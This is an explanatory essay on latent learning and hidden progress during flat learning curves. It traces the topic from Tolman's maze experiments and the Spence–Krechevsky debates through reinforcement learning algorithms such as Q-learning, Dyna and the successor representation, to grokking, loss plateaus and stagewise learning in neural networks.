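In a 1948 article, *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*, Tolman argued that rats learn a rough map of their surroundings and use it to work out a route when they need one. He compared the brain to a map room. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* explains that the stimulus–response theorists of his day compared it to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements.

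The maze experiments support the first conclusion better than the second. A rat could do well on day 12 without a map, just by remembering which turns lead to blind alleys. A test for a map has to require a route that the rat has never taken. In 1946, Tolman and two colleagues taught rats a roundabout path to food, then blocked it and opened a fan of new paths. Many of the rats took one that led almost straight towards the food. But Kim points out in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* that several later studies failed to replicate the result. The rats may also have been heading for a lamp near the food.

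Tolman's position was probably less modern than it sounds. Philosophers and psychologists often treat the 1948 article as the moment he gave up behaviourism for mental representations, but Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that this interpretation reads later psychology into the article.

### Was there really no reward?

The unfed rats found no food in the maze, but each run ended when somebody took them home, where they later ate. Strengthening theorists could argue that getting out of the maze may have been a small reward that strengthened the correct turns a little each day.

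The never-fed group partly supports this reply. Its errors fell from about ten to about seven without any food, so either escape was rewarding or the rats were learning without reward and showing some of what they learned. Being handled and getting used to mazes probably helped too. Karn and Porter reported in 1946 that this kind of general experience made rats better at learning a maze later.

But a small reward should produce a small improvement, and that is what the rats showed until day 11. The reply still has to explain why one meal then removed more than half of the remaining errors. Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence, the leading strengthening theorists, eventually explained it by separating the strength of a habit from the motivation to use it. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes the quantities they used, which included habit strength, drive (hunger,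 for instance) and incentive. In a simplified version of their later theory, these multiply:

tendency to respond = habit × drive × incentive

Suppose the habit grows by the linear rule on every run, with or without food, at a learning rate of 0.1. After ten runs the habit is at 0.65. If drive is 1 and an empty box gives an incentive of 0.2, the tendency is only 0.13. When the rat finds food on the eleventh run, the incentive rises to 1 and the tendency to 0.69, the same as for a rat that has had food on all eleven runs.

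This fits the data well and also explains how correct turns could gain on wrong ones without food. A rat had to make every correct turn to reach the end but could skip blind alleys. But the formula partly agrees with Tolman, since reward now works mainly through incentive, which affects performance. Spence's theory even allowed habits to grow through practice alone, while Hull still held that learning needed some reward, however small.

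Another version of the reply is that exploring is its own reward. This is plausible, since mice in the labyrinth described earlier spent almost as much of the night there without water as with it. But novelty cannot explain why the rats learned to avoid blind alleys, because it would reward a rat for entering one at least as much as for passing it.

### Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty

The best test of this view came from its opponents. Spence and Ronald Lippitt, working at Iowa, used a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. Their rats had eaten and drunk as much as they wanted before each training session. For seven days each rat made two runs a day to each side, and after every run the experimenters moved it to a cage with other rats. They then made some rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first test run, hungry rats chose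 the food side more often than the water side, and thirsty rats did the reverse.

Escape and company may well have rewarded the rats, but equally on both sides, and every rat had practised both turns 14 times. Neither the reward nor the amount of practice can explain why a hungry rat would go left, so the rat must have learned something about what was on that side.

Spence's answer was that a rat that sees food may make small anticipatory movements, such as licking or chewing, even when it is full. These movements could become associated with the left arm and be stronger when the rat is hungry. This explanation keeps the terms stimulus and response, but the movements now carry the information that food is on the left, so little of the disagreement with Tolman remains.

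A second experiment by the same pair gave evidence against Tolman's view. This time the rats were thirsty throughout training, again with water on one side and food on the other. When the experimenters made them hungry instead, the rats kept going to the water side. They also switched to the food no sooner than rats that had never seen any food there. Tolman thought that strong needs narrow what an animal learns about its surroundings. If so, motivation affects learning as well as performance, and it is too simple to say that only performance needs a motive.

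Dozens of similar experiments followed, and Donald Thistlethwaite, who reviewed them in 1951, concluded that latent learning was real, though not every design produced it. Results were least consistent when rats trained under one strong need were tested on what they had learned about another. By then the strengthening theorists could explain most of the positive results with incentives, and the argument faded without a clear resolution. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks published between 1948 and 2004 and listed among their persistent errors the claim that the experiments proved unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement.

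That seems fair. The experiments show that food affects how much of its knowledge a rat uses, and that a rat can learn which side has food without being rewarded more for going there. But they cannot rule out every kind of reward.

A newer experiment makes the old reply harder to defend. Zhang, Witten and colleagues (2025), in *A novel behavioral paradigm in mice for studying learning of environmental structures*, built a maze whose layout they could change between sessions, with goals in fixed places. At the start of a session the mice explored without reward. When a visual cue then marked the goal where a reward was available, the mice immediately took the best route to it, which required five to seven left or right turns. A mouse choosing at random at each junction would get five turns right about once in 32 attempts, and seven about once in 128. A general reward for exploring or leaving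 could hardly have prepared the mice for whichever goal the cue would later mark.

When the researchers temporarily inhibited the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory and navigation, the mice made wrong turns. The mice also explored the goal locations less, so some errors may reflect a lack of experience rather than a failure to use it. Older studies of whether latent learning survives hippocampal damage in rats have produced conflicting results.

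### Learning without reward in an algorithm

Zhang and colleagues also point out that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, could not have learned their task during exploration. Q-learning stores a number Q for every action in every situation, which estimates the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each move it applies

Q(now, action) becomes Q(now, action) + a[r + γ·(highest Q at the next situation) − Q(now, action)]

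If all the numbers start at 0 and every reward is 0, the bracket is always 0 and the numbers never change. An agent that has wandered through a maze for ten days then has the same numbers as one that has never been there.

This kind of learning is *model-free*, because the agent stores how good its actions are but not where they lead. A *model-based* agent stores where each action leads and what reward it brings, and uses this to calculate values when it needs them. It can learn where a turn leads even when there is no food at the end.

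A model-based agent that has walked through a maze with three situations in a row, 1, 2 and 3, has learned that moving forward leads from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 out of the maze. If it then finds a reward of 1 for the last move, it can work out the value of each situation backwards from there, without any further runs. With a discount factor of 0.5, situation 3 is worth 1, situation 2 is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and situation 1 is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

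An agent that plans with a model has to do a lot of calculation in a large maze because it must consider many routes, and errors in its model lead to errors in its plans. A model-free agent only looks up its stored values, but it needs more experience to get them right.

### Dyna

Richard Sutton combined the two in Dyna, an algorithm he published in 1990. Dyna uses its model to generate imaginary experience, then learns from that experience with an ordinary model-free rule. The version based on Q-learning works as follows.

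1. The agent makes a move and observes the reward and the next situation.
2. It updates the Q for that move with the formula above.
3. It records in its model what the move led to.
4. It picks a move it has made before, looks up the result in the model, and updates the Q for that move as if it had just made it again.
5. It repeats step 4 a fixed number of times, then makes another real move.

In the row of three situations, with a learning rate of 1, an agent that wanders without reward fills in its model, but every Q stays at 0. When the agent first finds the reward, the Q for moving forward from 3 rises to 1. If the agent then picks the move from 2 to 3 in step 4, the Q for that move becomes 0.5, and if it later picks the move from 1 to 2, the Q for that one becomes 0.25. Plain Q-learning would need two more real runs to reach the same values.

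The difference is much larger in a maze like Tolman and Honzik's. With 14 junctions and one-step updates, plain Q-learning needs 13 further runs before the first junction gets any credit for the food. A Dyna agent that remembers two possible moves at each junction picks at random from 28 moves, and it has to pick 13 of them in order from the last junction back to the first. That takes an average of 13 × 28, or 364, imaginary moves. A computer can make that many almost instantly, and a rat would have had the whole night between day 11 and day 12 to make them.

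Rats may do something similar. Wilson and McNaughton found in 1994 that cells in the hippocampus repeat sequences from a maze while the rat sleeps. This could explain why Tolman's rats improved, but nobody recorded from their brains, so we don't know whether it caused the improvement.

*Phasor Agents* (Trappe, 2026) compares replay of this sort with Dyna in a small test. Its agent is built from coupled oscillators, and it replays and varies its recent experience in a phase loosely modelled on dreaming sleep. After exploring without reward, the agent could succeed as soon as a reward appeared and find its way around new obstacles. In one maze experiment, replay raised its success rate by 45.5 percentage points. Trappe describes the experiments as small-scale and not meant to compete with large systems, so they mainly show that replay can produce Tolman's effect in an unusual kind of network.

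### The successor representation

In 1993, Peter Dayan proposed a compromise called the *successor representation*, which needs neither replay nor a search through possible routes. For each situation, the agent stores how often it can expect to visit every other situation from there, giving less weight to later visits. For the same row of situations and a discount of 0.5, the agent stores three rows of numbers.

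| Starting from | Visits to 1 | Visits to 2 | Visits to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Situation 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Situation 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The present situation counts as 1, the next as 0.5 and the one after that as 0.25. To get the value of a situation, the agent multiplies each number in its row by the reward at that situation and adds the results. With no rewards anywhere, every value is 0. Put a reward of 1 at situation 3, and the value of situation 1 becomes

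1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25

at once, with no further trials. If there is also a reward of 0.4 at situation 2, the value becomes 0.45.

The agent learns the rows with the temporal-difference formula, except that the error now concerns visits instead of reward:

row(now) becomes row(now) + a[1 for the present situation + γ·row(next) − row(now)]

With a learning rate of 1, the row for situation 1 is (1, 0, 0) after the first run, (1, 0.5, 0) after the second and (1, 0.5, 0.25) after the third. There is a prediction error on every run until the row is correct, even though there is no reward. An agent can therefore learn in the same small steps as before without any change in its performance.

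The rows depend on how the agent behaved when it learned them. If it went into a dead end half the time at both situation 1 and situation 2, its row for situation 1 would be (1, 0.25, 0.0625), and the reward at 3 would give situation 1 a value of only 0.0625. That is still better than a dead end, so the agent would go the right way in this simple maze, but it might not in a more complicated one.

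An agent with the successor representation adapts less easily to a change in the maze than to a change in the reward. Suppose a door opens directly from situation 1 to situation 3. A model-based agent that learns of the door can immediately recalculate the value of situation 1 as 0.5. An agent with the successor representation still has the old row, so it will keep valuing situation 1 at 0.25 until it has used the new route or replayed it.

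| | Q-learning | Successor representation | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | The value of each action | Expected visits to each situation | Where each action leads |
| Learns from unrewarded wandering | No | Yes | Yes |
| When food appears at a known place | Needs more runs | Adjusts at once | Adjusts after calculation |
| When a new door opens | Needs more runs | Needs more runs or replay | Adjusts after calculation |

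Blodgett's design changes only the food, so it cannot distinguish the last two columns, but experiments that change the route can. Ida Momennejad and colleagues reported in 2017 that people adapted better when rewards moved than when the paths between situations changed. This suggests that people relied on something like the successor representation, but only partly, since pure successor learners would not have adapted to the new paths at all.

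### MERLIN in a T-maze

These algorithms are easy to run when someone has already divided the maze into numbered situations. An agent that sees only images has to work out what to remember. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an agent could learn this from reward in a simulated T-maze, where each episode had three phases.

1. The agent collected four apples, worth 1 point each, in the maze. Each arm also contained a random object that it could not pick up and that was worth nothing.
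2. It walked down a long corridor collecting more apples.
3. It returned to the maze, where a glass box now displayed one of the two objects. Closed doors hid the arms, and the agent could open only one. It scored 10 for finding the matching object and lost 3 for the other.

An agent that guessed would average 3.5 points in the last phase. Two agents trained entirely by reward, one of which had a large external memory, did no better than chance. Wayne and colleagues' agent, MERLIN, learned to choose the correct arm.

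Both the successful agent and one of the failures had plenty of memory, but they learned in different ways what to store. A policy gradient trained every part of the two reward-trained agents, but for practical reasons it could trace a result back only 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds. These agents saw the objects long before the final choice, so a correct choice could never directly reinforce storing them.

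MERLIN has a separate part that learns by prediction. This part compresses each moment's input from around 10,000 numbers to 200, stores the result in memory, and learns to reconstruct the input and anticipate what comes next. An object in the arm of a maze affects what the agent sees, so it goes into memory whether or not it is worth anything. The policy can read this memory and is the only part that learns by policy gradient. When MERLIN saw the glass box, its policy retrieved the first-phase memory of the same object.

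MERLIN's memory training did use some reward information, because the predictor also had to predict the return. In a navigation task, the agent performed badly when the weight on that prediction was very low or very high. With a very low weight, the compressed record left out what mattered for reward, and with a very high weight, it left out nearly everything else.

MERLIN also had an advantage over Blodgett's rats, which had no warning that what they learned would matter later. MERLIN went through the three phases many times during training and received a reward whenever it remembered correctly, so it could learn that the objects would matter. Only the positions of the objects were new in each episode.

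### Knowledge that a network can recite but not use

This evidence suggests that a network that learns to predict everything it sees, as language models do, should pick up a good deal of latent knowledge. But Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, found that such a network can store a fact without being able to use it for a new purpose.

One of their tests used 4,096 codebooks, each matching 40 input symbols with output symbols drawn from a set of 128. The researchers trained a network on the full list for each codebook and on many messages encoded with it. For some codebooks, they left certain symbols out of all the messages but kept them in the lists. When the network then had to encode a message made up of only those symbols, it scored close to zero. Yet it could reproduce the list from memory, and it could encode the same message if the list was included in its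 input.

A second test used facts and their reversals, such as "X are fiercer than Y" and "Y are meeker than X". The network trained on 20,000 facts in one direction and 19,800 of their reversals. It almost never got the remaining 200 reversals right, although it had learned the original facts and could reverse them when they were in its input.

When the material contained strong associations, a network could often answer questions about facts that its training had never stated. For example, the pattern that most birds have wings helped with a question about eagles. The network struggled when it had to use one specific fact in a way that its training had never required.

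Lampinen and colleagues ran the closest test to Tolman's, using 3,072 simulated mazes. Each had 49 rooms and 20 objects, and the agent could see only a five-by-five patch of squares around itself. It learned by reinforcement to go to 15 of the objects on request. During training it passed the other five many times but never had to go to them. Training also required it to reconstruct everything it saw, as MERLIN's did. When the researchers then asked for one of the five, the agent did far worse than with the other 15. Some of its successes probably came from searching the maze from scratch.

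They then gave the networks a form of *episodic memory*, a record of particular past experiences. Before each task, they placed three to seven earlier episodes in the network's input, including at least one that contained the necessary information. With this help, the networks did very well on the codebooks and the reversals. In the mazes, the agent improved significantly on the five objects but still did much worse on them than on the others. Irrelevant episodes gave no such benefit, so the extra input alone does not explain the improvement.

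Episodic memory helped only if the network had learned to use information in its input. Without training examples that encouraged this, networks with the same episodic memory scored about 12% on the reversals and 6% on the codebooks. In the mazes, training on 100 layouts instead of 3,072 also removed most of the benefit.

The main limitation is that the researchers chose the episodes. In one version of the maze task, they even selected episodes that began at or near the agent's current position. A real agent would have to find the right episode among everything it had experienced, which may well be the harder problem.

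Tolman's distinction doesn't fully account for these failures. His unfed rats had the knowledge but lacked a motive to use it. Lampinen and colleagues' networks were under the same pressure to answer correctly as on any other question, but the information in their weights was stored in a form tied to the task on which they had learned it. So a poor score may come from missing knowledge, a missing motive, or knowledge that the learner has but can't use to answer that question. Xiong and colleagues have since tried a version of Blodgett's design on language models, where the same ambiguity arises.

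### An agent that does not know its future tasks

Most reinforcement learning gives an agent one task and resets it after every episode, so an agent can do well by learning only what earns reward. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, argue that this is too narrow for an agent that must keep learning through one uninterrupted life. Its objectives will change, and nobody can list them in advance. Rewards may be rare or late. Its actions also determine what it sees, so if it explores only where the present reward leads, it will have little relevant experience to use when the task changes.

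One of their ten requirements for such an agent is therefore that it should acquire knowledge and skills without relying on the reward that will later make them useful, then apply them quickly once that reward appears, much as Blodgett's rats did. Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation in which a single agent meets all ten. They offer the list as an opinion about what to aim for, and acknowledge that an agent might learn continually without meeting every requirement.

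Deciding what to learn is difficult. They also require the agent to work within fixed limits on storage and computation, so it cannot record everything in case it becomes useful. Present reward gives only limited guidance about future needs, but MERLIN did worse when its memory took too little account of present reward.

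## Whether anything is learned while the curve is flat

Tolman's rats learned a maze while their errors hardly fell, but they had no reason to hurry because they got no food at the end. A flat curve is harder to explain when the learner is hungry and gets a reward for every correct choice. The learner may be stuck, or it may be changing in ways that do not affect its score. The same question arises when a learner makes almost no mistakes, because its score has little room to improve. Psychologists tested both cases by changing which choice earned the reward and measuring how long the learner took to adjust.

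### Swapping the cues while rats still choose at chance

Kenneth Spence rejected Krechevsky's idea, taken from Lashley, that practice before the solution contributes nothing to it. In his 1936 theory, the rat learns from every trial. *Position Preference and Discrimination Learning* (Goer, 1954) explains the theory in detail. A rat facing two cards has some tendency to choose each side and some tendency to choose each card, and it picks the side where the two tendencies add up to more. Food strengthens both tendencies behind a choice and failure weakens them, with strong tendencies losing more than weak ones. Spence assumed that rats start with strong tendencies towards sides and only weak ones towards either card, so at first the side determines every choice.

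In a simplified version, suppose food adds 2 to the strength of the chosen side and the chosen card, and failure reduces both by 5%. The rat starts with strengths of 80 for left, 60 for right and 10 for each card. The black card is correct and alternates between left and right. The rat goes left on all of the first ten trials and finds food on five of them, so its score is at chance. During those trials the strength of black doubles to 20, while white falls to 7.7 and left falls to 70.5. From the eleventh trial on, the rat always chooses black.

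If the experimenter makes white correct after the tenth trial, this rat makes nine more errors, the last on the 14th trial after the swap. A rat with the same side habits but no preference between the cards makes three errors, the last on the sixth trial. On Krechevsky's view, the two rats should do equally well after the swap, because a rat that is still trying out sides has not yet considered the cards and so has nothing to unlearn.

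McCulloch and Pratt ran a test of this kind on rats before Spence published his theory, and others followed over the next decade or so. Each time, the experimenters first rewarded one cue and then switched the reward to the other.

| Experiment | Cues | Trials before the swap | Learning after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCulloch and Pratt | Two weights | Varied | More errors, in proportion to the earlier rewards |
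| Krechevsky | Rows of squares, vertical or horizontal | 20 | Faster than the control group |
| Krechevsky | The same | 40 | Slower |
| Ehrenfreund, normal platform | Upright and inverted triangles | 40 | No difference |
| Ehrenfreund, raised platform | The same | 40 | Slower |
| Bollinger | Black and white alleys | 20 | Slower |

Krechevsky used a jumping stand, on which a rat leaps from a platform at one of two cards. He whipped reluctant rats or beat their tails to make them jump. A rat that chose wrongly bumped its nose, fell into a net and had to jump again until it chose correctly. Krechevsky counted the result after 20 trials as support for his view and argued that 40 trials was too long, because by then the rats had begun to respond to the cards. Spence replied that Krechevsky had conceded the point, since the cards could interfere with later learning only if the rats had learned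 something about them.

The faster learning after 20 trials fits neither Krechevsky's theory, which predicts no effect, nor Spence's, which predicts a delay. A likely reason is that these rats had already practised jumping, while the control group started with no experience. Ehrenfreund and Bollinger avoided this problem by giving their control rats the same number of early trials, with each cue rewarded half the time.

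Spence also suspected that Krechevsky's rats had not looked at the squares, because a rat about to jump looks at where it will land, near the bottom of the card. Lashley rejected this, pointing out that a rat can see more than 300 degrees around itself, so an image of the card must have reached its eyes. Ehrenfreund settled the matter by changing the height of the platform. With the platform at its normal height, 40 trials with the wrong triangle did not slow later learning. When he raised the platform so that the rats faced the middle of the card, the same trials slowed later learning markedly.

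The conflicting results make sense if rats learn gradually about the cues they look at and little about the others. Later experiments by researchers sympathetic to Krechevsky also tended to support Spence, and by 1954 Goer, who sided with Spence, considered the dispute largely over. Krechevsky was partly right, though. Spence now had to say that a rat must first learn where to look, and that until it does, practice may teach it nothing about the card. So two rats can both score 50% for 40 trials even though only one has learned anything relevant.

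### Practice after mastery

The same swap can also test whether animals keep learning after they have mastered a task. In 1953 L. S. Reid trained rats to choose between black and white, gave some of them 150 extra trials after they had mastered the choice, and then reversed the reward. The rats with extra practice learned the reversed task faster than rats that were switched immediately after mastery. *Overlearning and Reversal of a Successive Discrimination Task* lists at least five more reports of this *overtraining reversal effect* from the following years.

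The result was puzzling because more rewards should make a habit harder to break. Under the policy gradient described earlier, an agent that chooses the old cue 99% of the time needs about 950 trials after the reversal before it chooses the new one 10% of the time. If extra practice has raised the old choice to 99.9%, the agent needs about 10,000 trials. The rats, however, switched sooner after extra practice.

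Nicholas Mackintosh explained this by proposing that rats first learn to attend to the feature that matters, then learn which value of it to choose. After a rat masters a brightness task, its choices stop changing, but its attention to brightness may still be growing. That attention remains useful when the task is reversed and the old choice becomes wrong. On this account, extra practice should help with reversal most when rats do not naturally attend to the relevant feature. In a left-or-right task, they already attend to position, so extra practice mainly strengthens the choice they will have to give up.

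Extra practice does not always speed up reversal. Tortora (1970), in *Overlearning Reversal in Rats in Spatial Discriminations*, calls the effect positive when overtraining speeds up reversal and negative when it slows it down. Tempone, Capehart and Decker (1971), in *Attentional processes in overtraining*, found no effect on choices. After the reversal, however, eye fixations suggested that attention shifted more in the overtrained group than in the group that had stopped at mastery. This supports Mackintosh's idea and shows that eye movements can reveal a change that choices do not. Researchers have disputed whether the reversal effect holds across species, including cats and monkeys.

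### Mice that had stopped improving

More recently, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2025), in *Do Mice Grok?*, looked for continuing change in brain recordings from mice whose behaviour had levelled off. They reanalysed data from Berners-Lee, Shtrahman and colleagues (2023), in *Experience-dependent evolution of odor mixture representations in piriform cortex*. The mice had learned to pick out one target smell from hundreds of others. Each smell was a mixture of three chemicals from a set of 13, and during training the other mixtures contained none of the target's three. A mouse licked to the right for the target and to the left for anything else.

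The mice mastered the task in eight days and then continued for 18 more. During those 18 days, the experimenters recorded neurons in the posterior piriform cortex, a brain area that processes smells. They recorded about 15 to 20 neurons a day from each of four mice, with 200 to 300 trials a day.

Kumar and colleagues counted how often each neuron fired in the last half-second of the mouse's time to respond, and analysed the counts in three ways.

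1. They trained a simple statistical classifier on nine-tenths of a day's trials and had it guess from the neurons whether each remaining trial was the target. Its accuracy rose over the 18 days.
2. They compared the average pattern of activity for the target with that for the other smells. In most of the mice, the two patterns became more different.
3. They treated each trial as a point in space, with one coordinate per neuron, and found the flat boundary that left the widest gap between target and non-target points. The distance from the boundary to the nearest points, called the *margin*, also grew.

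A wider margin could matter for new smells. A mixture that shares one chemical with the target produces a point closer to the boundary, and that point may fall on the wrong side while the margin is narrow. Berners-Lee and colleagues tested the mice on such mixtures after the extra training, and the mice with more extra training tended to do better. The mice therefore seem to have gained something from the extra days that their scores on the training smells did not show.

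The evidence is suggestive but thin. The experimenters recorded a different random sample of neurons each day, and Kumar and colleagues smoothed the daily results because they were noisy. They measured the margin from the closest 1% of trials (two trials on a day with 200) and from the closest 5%. They also left out one mouse's last few days, when the classifier's accuracy fell far below chance although the mouse was still performing well. In another mouse, the patterns for target and non-target smells became slightly more similar.

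The recordings don't show that the extra training caused the change, either. The data include no mice that smelled the same mixtures for 18 days without doing the task, so exposure alone might have sharpened the responses. The experimenters also tested the difficult mixtures only after the extra training, so they couldn't tell when each mouse became able to handle them. Kumar and colleagues propose recording hundreds of neurons and including a few difficult mixtures every day from the start of training, which would solve the second problem.

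It is also unclear whether the mice use the information that the classifier finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, cautions that researchers should consider carefully what follows from finding information in a network. The same caution applies to mice, because a classifier may read a smell more accurately from the cortex on day 26 than on day 8 without the mouse relying on the difference.

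A learner can keep changing when it is already right, partly because a network's usual training error keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in a right answer. A small network that Kumar and colleagues trained on a simulated version of the smell task behaved this way. Its training error had levelled off after 1,000 passes through the data, when the network still confused the target with mixtures that shared a chemical with it. Over the next 8,000 passes, the network learned to tell them apart, although it never trained on those mixtures.

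They suggest that the same process explains the overtraining reversal effect. Extra practice improves the learner's internal description of the smells, and after a reversal the learner can keep that description and change only how it responds. Their simulation does not test this properly, because it compares a trained network with one that starts from random weights. Reid compared rats that had just mastered the task with rats that had practised longer. The equivalent test would reverse the task for copies of the network saved after 1,000 and 9,000 passes, and compare how fast they relearn.

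### Attention that changes before the score

The title of Kumar and colleagues' paper refers to *grokking*, a pattern that Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022. Power's group trained small networks on part of the table for an arithmetic operation. The networks soon got the training examples right but failed on the rest of the table. Many passes through the training examples later, they abruptly began to get the rest right too. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network added numbers, and found that the parts of this method had been forming while the network's score on the examples left out of training was still flat.

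In grokking, a network first memorises its examples. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found a plateau in a network that could not succeed by memorising because it saw new examples at every step. The network had to read 16 numbers and write 16 more. The first output copies the first input, and each later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs, minus 17 if the sum is 17 or more. For inputs that begin 5, 9, 14, the outputs begin 5, 14, 6.

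They used a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind most language models. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention sets how much each earlier token contributes to the current calculation. To write the third output correctly, the network needs to attend to the second and third inputs and ignore everything else. Gopalani and Hu therefore measured

attention progress = attention on the correct positions / total attention

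The loss, which measures the network's prediction error, stayed nearly flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Attention progress rose much more gradually, from near 0 to about 0.8 over all of training. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell while attention progress increased noticeably.

During the plateau, the network quickly learned to copy the first number, the easiest part of the task. For the other positions, it tended to repeat the same number, and at the peak about 80% of outputs matched the next one. Gopalani and Hu found similar repetition early in the training of two families of large language models, Pythia and OLMo. The repetition is therefore not limited to small networks, though this finding does not show that the large models were also making hidden progress in attention.

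During training, they also multiplied the network's attention on the correct positions by ten, which made it solve the task sooner, and by 0.5 or 0.2, which made the plateau last much longer. They then gave a new network the attention settings of a fully trained one and retrained only the later parts. It learned quickly and without a real plateau. Giving it the trained values of its other main parts did not have this effect.

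These interventions are much stronger evidence than the rise in attention progress alone. They show that attention was the bottleneck, so the slow change during the plateau was part of solving the task. But the network was learning to predict the correct next token, and training supplied that token at every position. A learner that receives only a reward may get no information while it is failing.

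### Easy problems that unlock hard ones

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, give a mathematical account of when a network trained by reward will stay on a plateau. In their task, the network starts from a given state, applies a list of instructions in order, and gets a reward only if the final state is correct. They assume that it can already carry out any single instruction perfectly, so it only has to learn which instruction to apply next. Training uses REINFORCE, the policy gradient method described earlier.

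The network can provably learn short lists from this reward alone. For an untrained network, the gradient shrinks exponentially with list length, so beyond a critical length the network has almost no gradient to follow. Supervised training, which gives the correct answer at every step, can still succeed with those longer lists.

A rough calculation shows why a mixture of lengths helps. If the network picks the right instruction with probability q at each step, it completes a list of L steps correctly with probability about q^L.

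| q | 4 steps | 8 steps | 32 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.4% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.8 | 41% | 17% | 0.08% | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 66% | 19% | 0.14% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 72% | 28% |

An untrained network learns first from the four-step lists because it sometimes gets them right. As q rises, it begins to solve eight-step lists, and later 32-step ones. Huang and colleagues call this an *implicit curriculum*, since the network moves from easy problems to hard ones without anyone having put them in order. If each length is only a small multiple of the one before, progress is steady, because the network starts to get useful rewards from the next length before it has learned all it can from the current one.

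With only four-step and 128-step lists, there is a long gap between learning the short lists and learning the long ones. At q = 0.95 the network solves 81% of the short lists, so it learns less from them, but it still fails on nearly all of the long ones. Training on the short lists, where failures are increasingly rare, has to raise q close to 0.99 before the long lists provide much reward. The score on the long lists then rises quickly. Huang and colleagues also trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. Training on a full range of lengths gave steady progress, while wide gaps between lengths led to long plateaus, some of which ended in a jump while others did not end.

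Here the network does learn while its curve for long lists is flat, but it learns from the short lists. If it had trained only on long lists, it would have had almost nothing to learn from. The theory assumes that the network already has every basic skill and that lists of all lengths use the same one. Easy problems would not help in this way with a hard problem that requires a skill they never exercise.

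### Agents that change policy in stages

A plateau can also mean that an agent has found a simple policy that works some of the time. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese on a grid. In about a third of episodes, the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agent went through three policies.

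1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It always headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

The systematic early policies resemble the position habits that Krechevsky saw in his rats, although the agent learned by ordinary policy gradient steps. The agent's *regret*, the best possible average return minus its own, fell sharply at each change of policy.

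Elliott and colleagues explain the stages by a trade-off between performance and simplicity. They measure how complicated a policy is with the *local learning coefficient*, λ (lambda). Roughly speaking, λ is low if many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well, and high if the weights have to be finely tuned. In an idealised learner that weighs up policies by Bayesian statistics, the favoured policy after n episodes is the one with the lowest value of approximately

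n × regret + λ × log n

Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.1 and a λ of 10, and a complicated one has no regret and a λ of 50. The learner favours the policy with the lower score. After 1,000 episodes that is the simple policy, which scores 169 to the complicated one's 345. After 10,000 episodes it is the complicated policy, which scores 461 to the simple one's 1,092. The learner switches after about 3,200 episodes. Until then its behaviour hardly changes, even though each episode adds evidence for the better policy.

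A network trained by policy gradient does not make this calculation, so although the theory predicts the order of the stages, it does not prove that anything builds up between them. In the grid experiment, λ rose in steps as the regret fell in steps. Unlike attention progress, which rose while the score was flat, λ mostly rose when the score did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents learn in stages, but weak evidence that they make hidden progress within a stage.

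### How to tell hidden progress from none

The simplest objection to the idea of hidden progress is that an agent with no successes has nothing to learn from and may just be waiting for a lucky success. The curve would look equally flat whether the probability of success was rising from 1% to 2% or staying at 1%.

More attempts can separate these two cases. A researcher can save one copy of the agent at the start of the plateau and another near the end, but needs about 2,300 attempts from each to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2%. If successes are much rarer, this would take too many attempts, but the researcher could instead resume training from each copy many times and record how long each run takes to improve. If the agent learned nothing during the plateau and only needs a lucky success, both copies will take equally long on average, just as a late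 error in Bower's experiment didn't predict how soon the person would learn. If the later copy improves sooner on average, the agent learned something during the plateau. Spence used similar logic in his swap, judging early practice by its effect on later learning. When training includes easy problems, the researcher would have to repeat the comparison without them to find out where the progress came from.

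Scoring can hide gradual progress. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparently sudden gains in language models come from scores that give no credit for partly correct answers. In the table of lists above, as q rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the network chooses the right instruction more reliably, but the score for 128 steps stays close to zero. A two-way choice can also hide progress, as it did when the rat's preference for black doubled but it kept turning left.

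All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual learning look sudden, so a learner may be changing while its curve is flat. To check, researchers can score the same agent more finely, for example by the share of steps it gets right or the probability it gives to the right answer. In animals, they can measure hesitation or eye movements. If the finer score rises steadily, the jump came from the all-or-nothing scoring. That does not explain Gopalani and Hu's plateau, because the loss, which is already a fine-grained score, was nearly flat too.

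Hindsight is a more serious problem for internal measures. A researcher could plot thousands of quantities in a network, and some will rise before a jump by chance. If 1,000 of them drifted at random, about 500 would be higher at the end of the plateau than at the start. A researcher who already knows when the jump came can pick one that rose at the right time and call it hidden progress. Gopalani and Hu based their measure on the task, which determines where the network should attend. But defining that measure required knowing the solution, so it is hard to apply to a language model learning something new. Kumar and colleagues chose their measures to reanalyse existing recordings, after Berners-Lee and colleagues had reported a rise in the classifier's accuracy.

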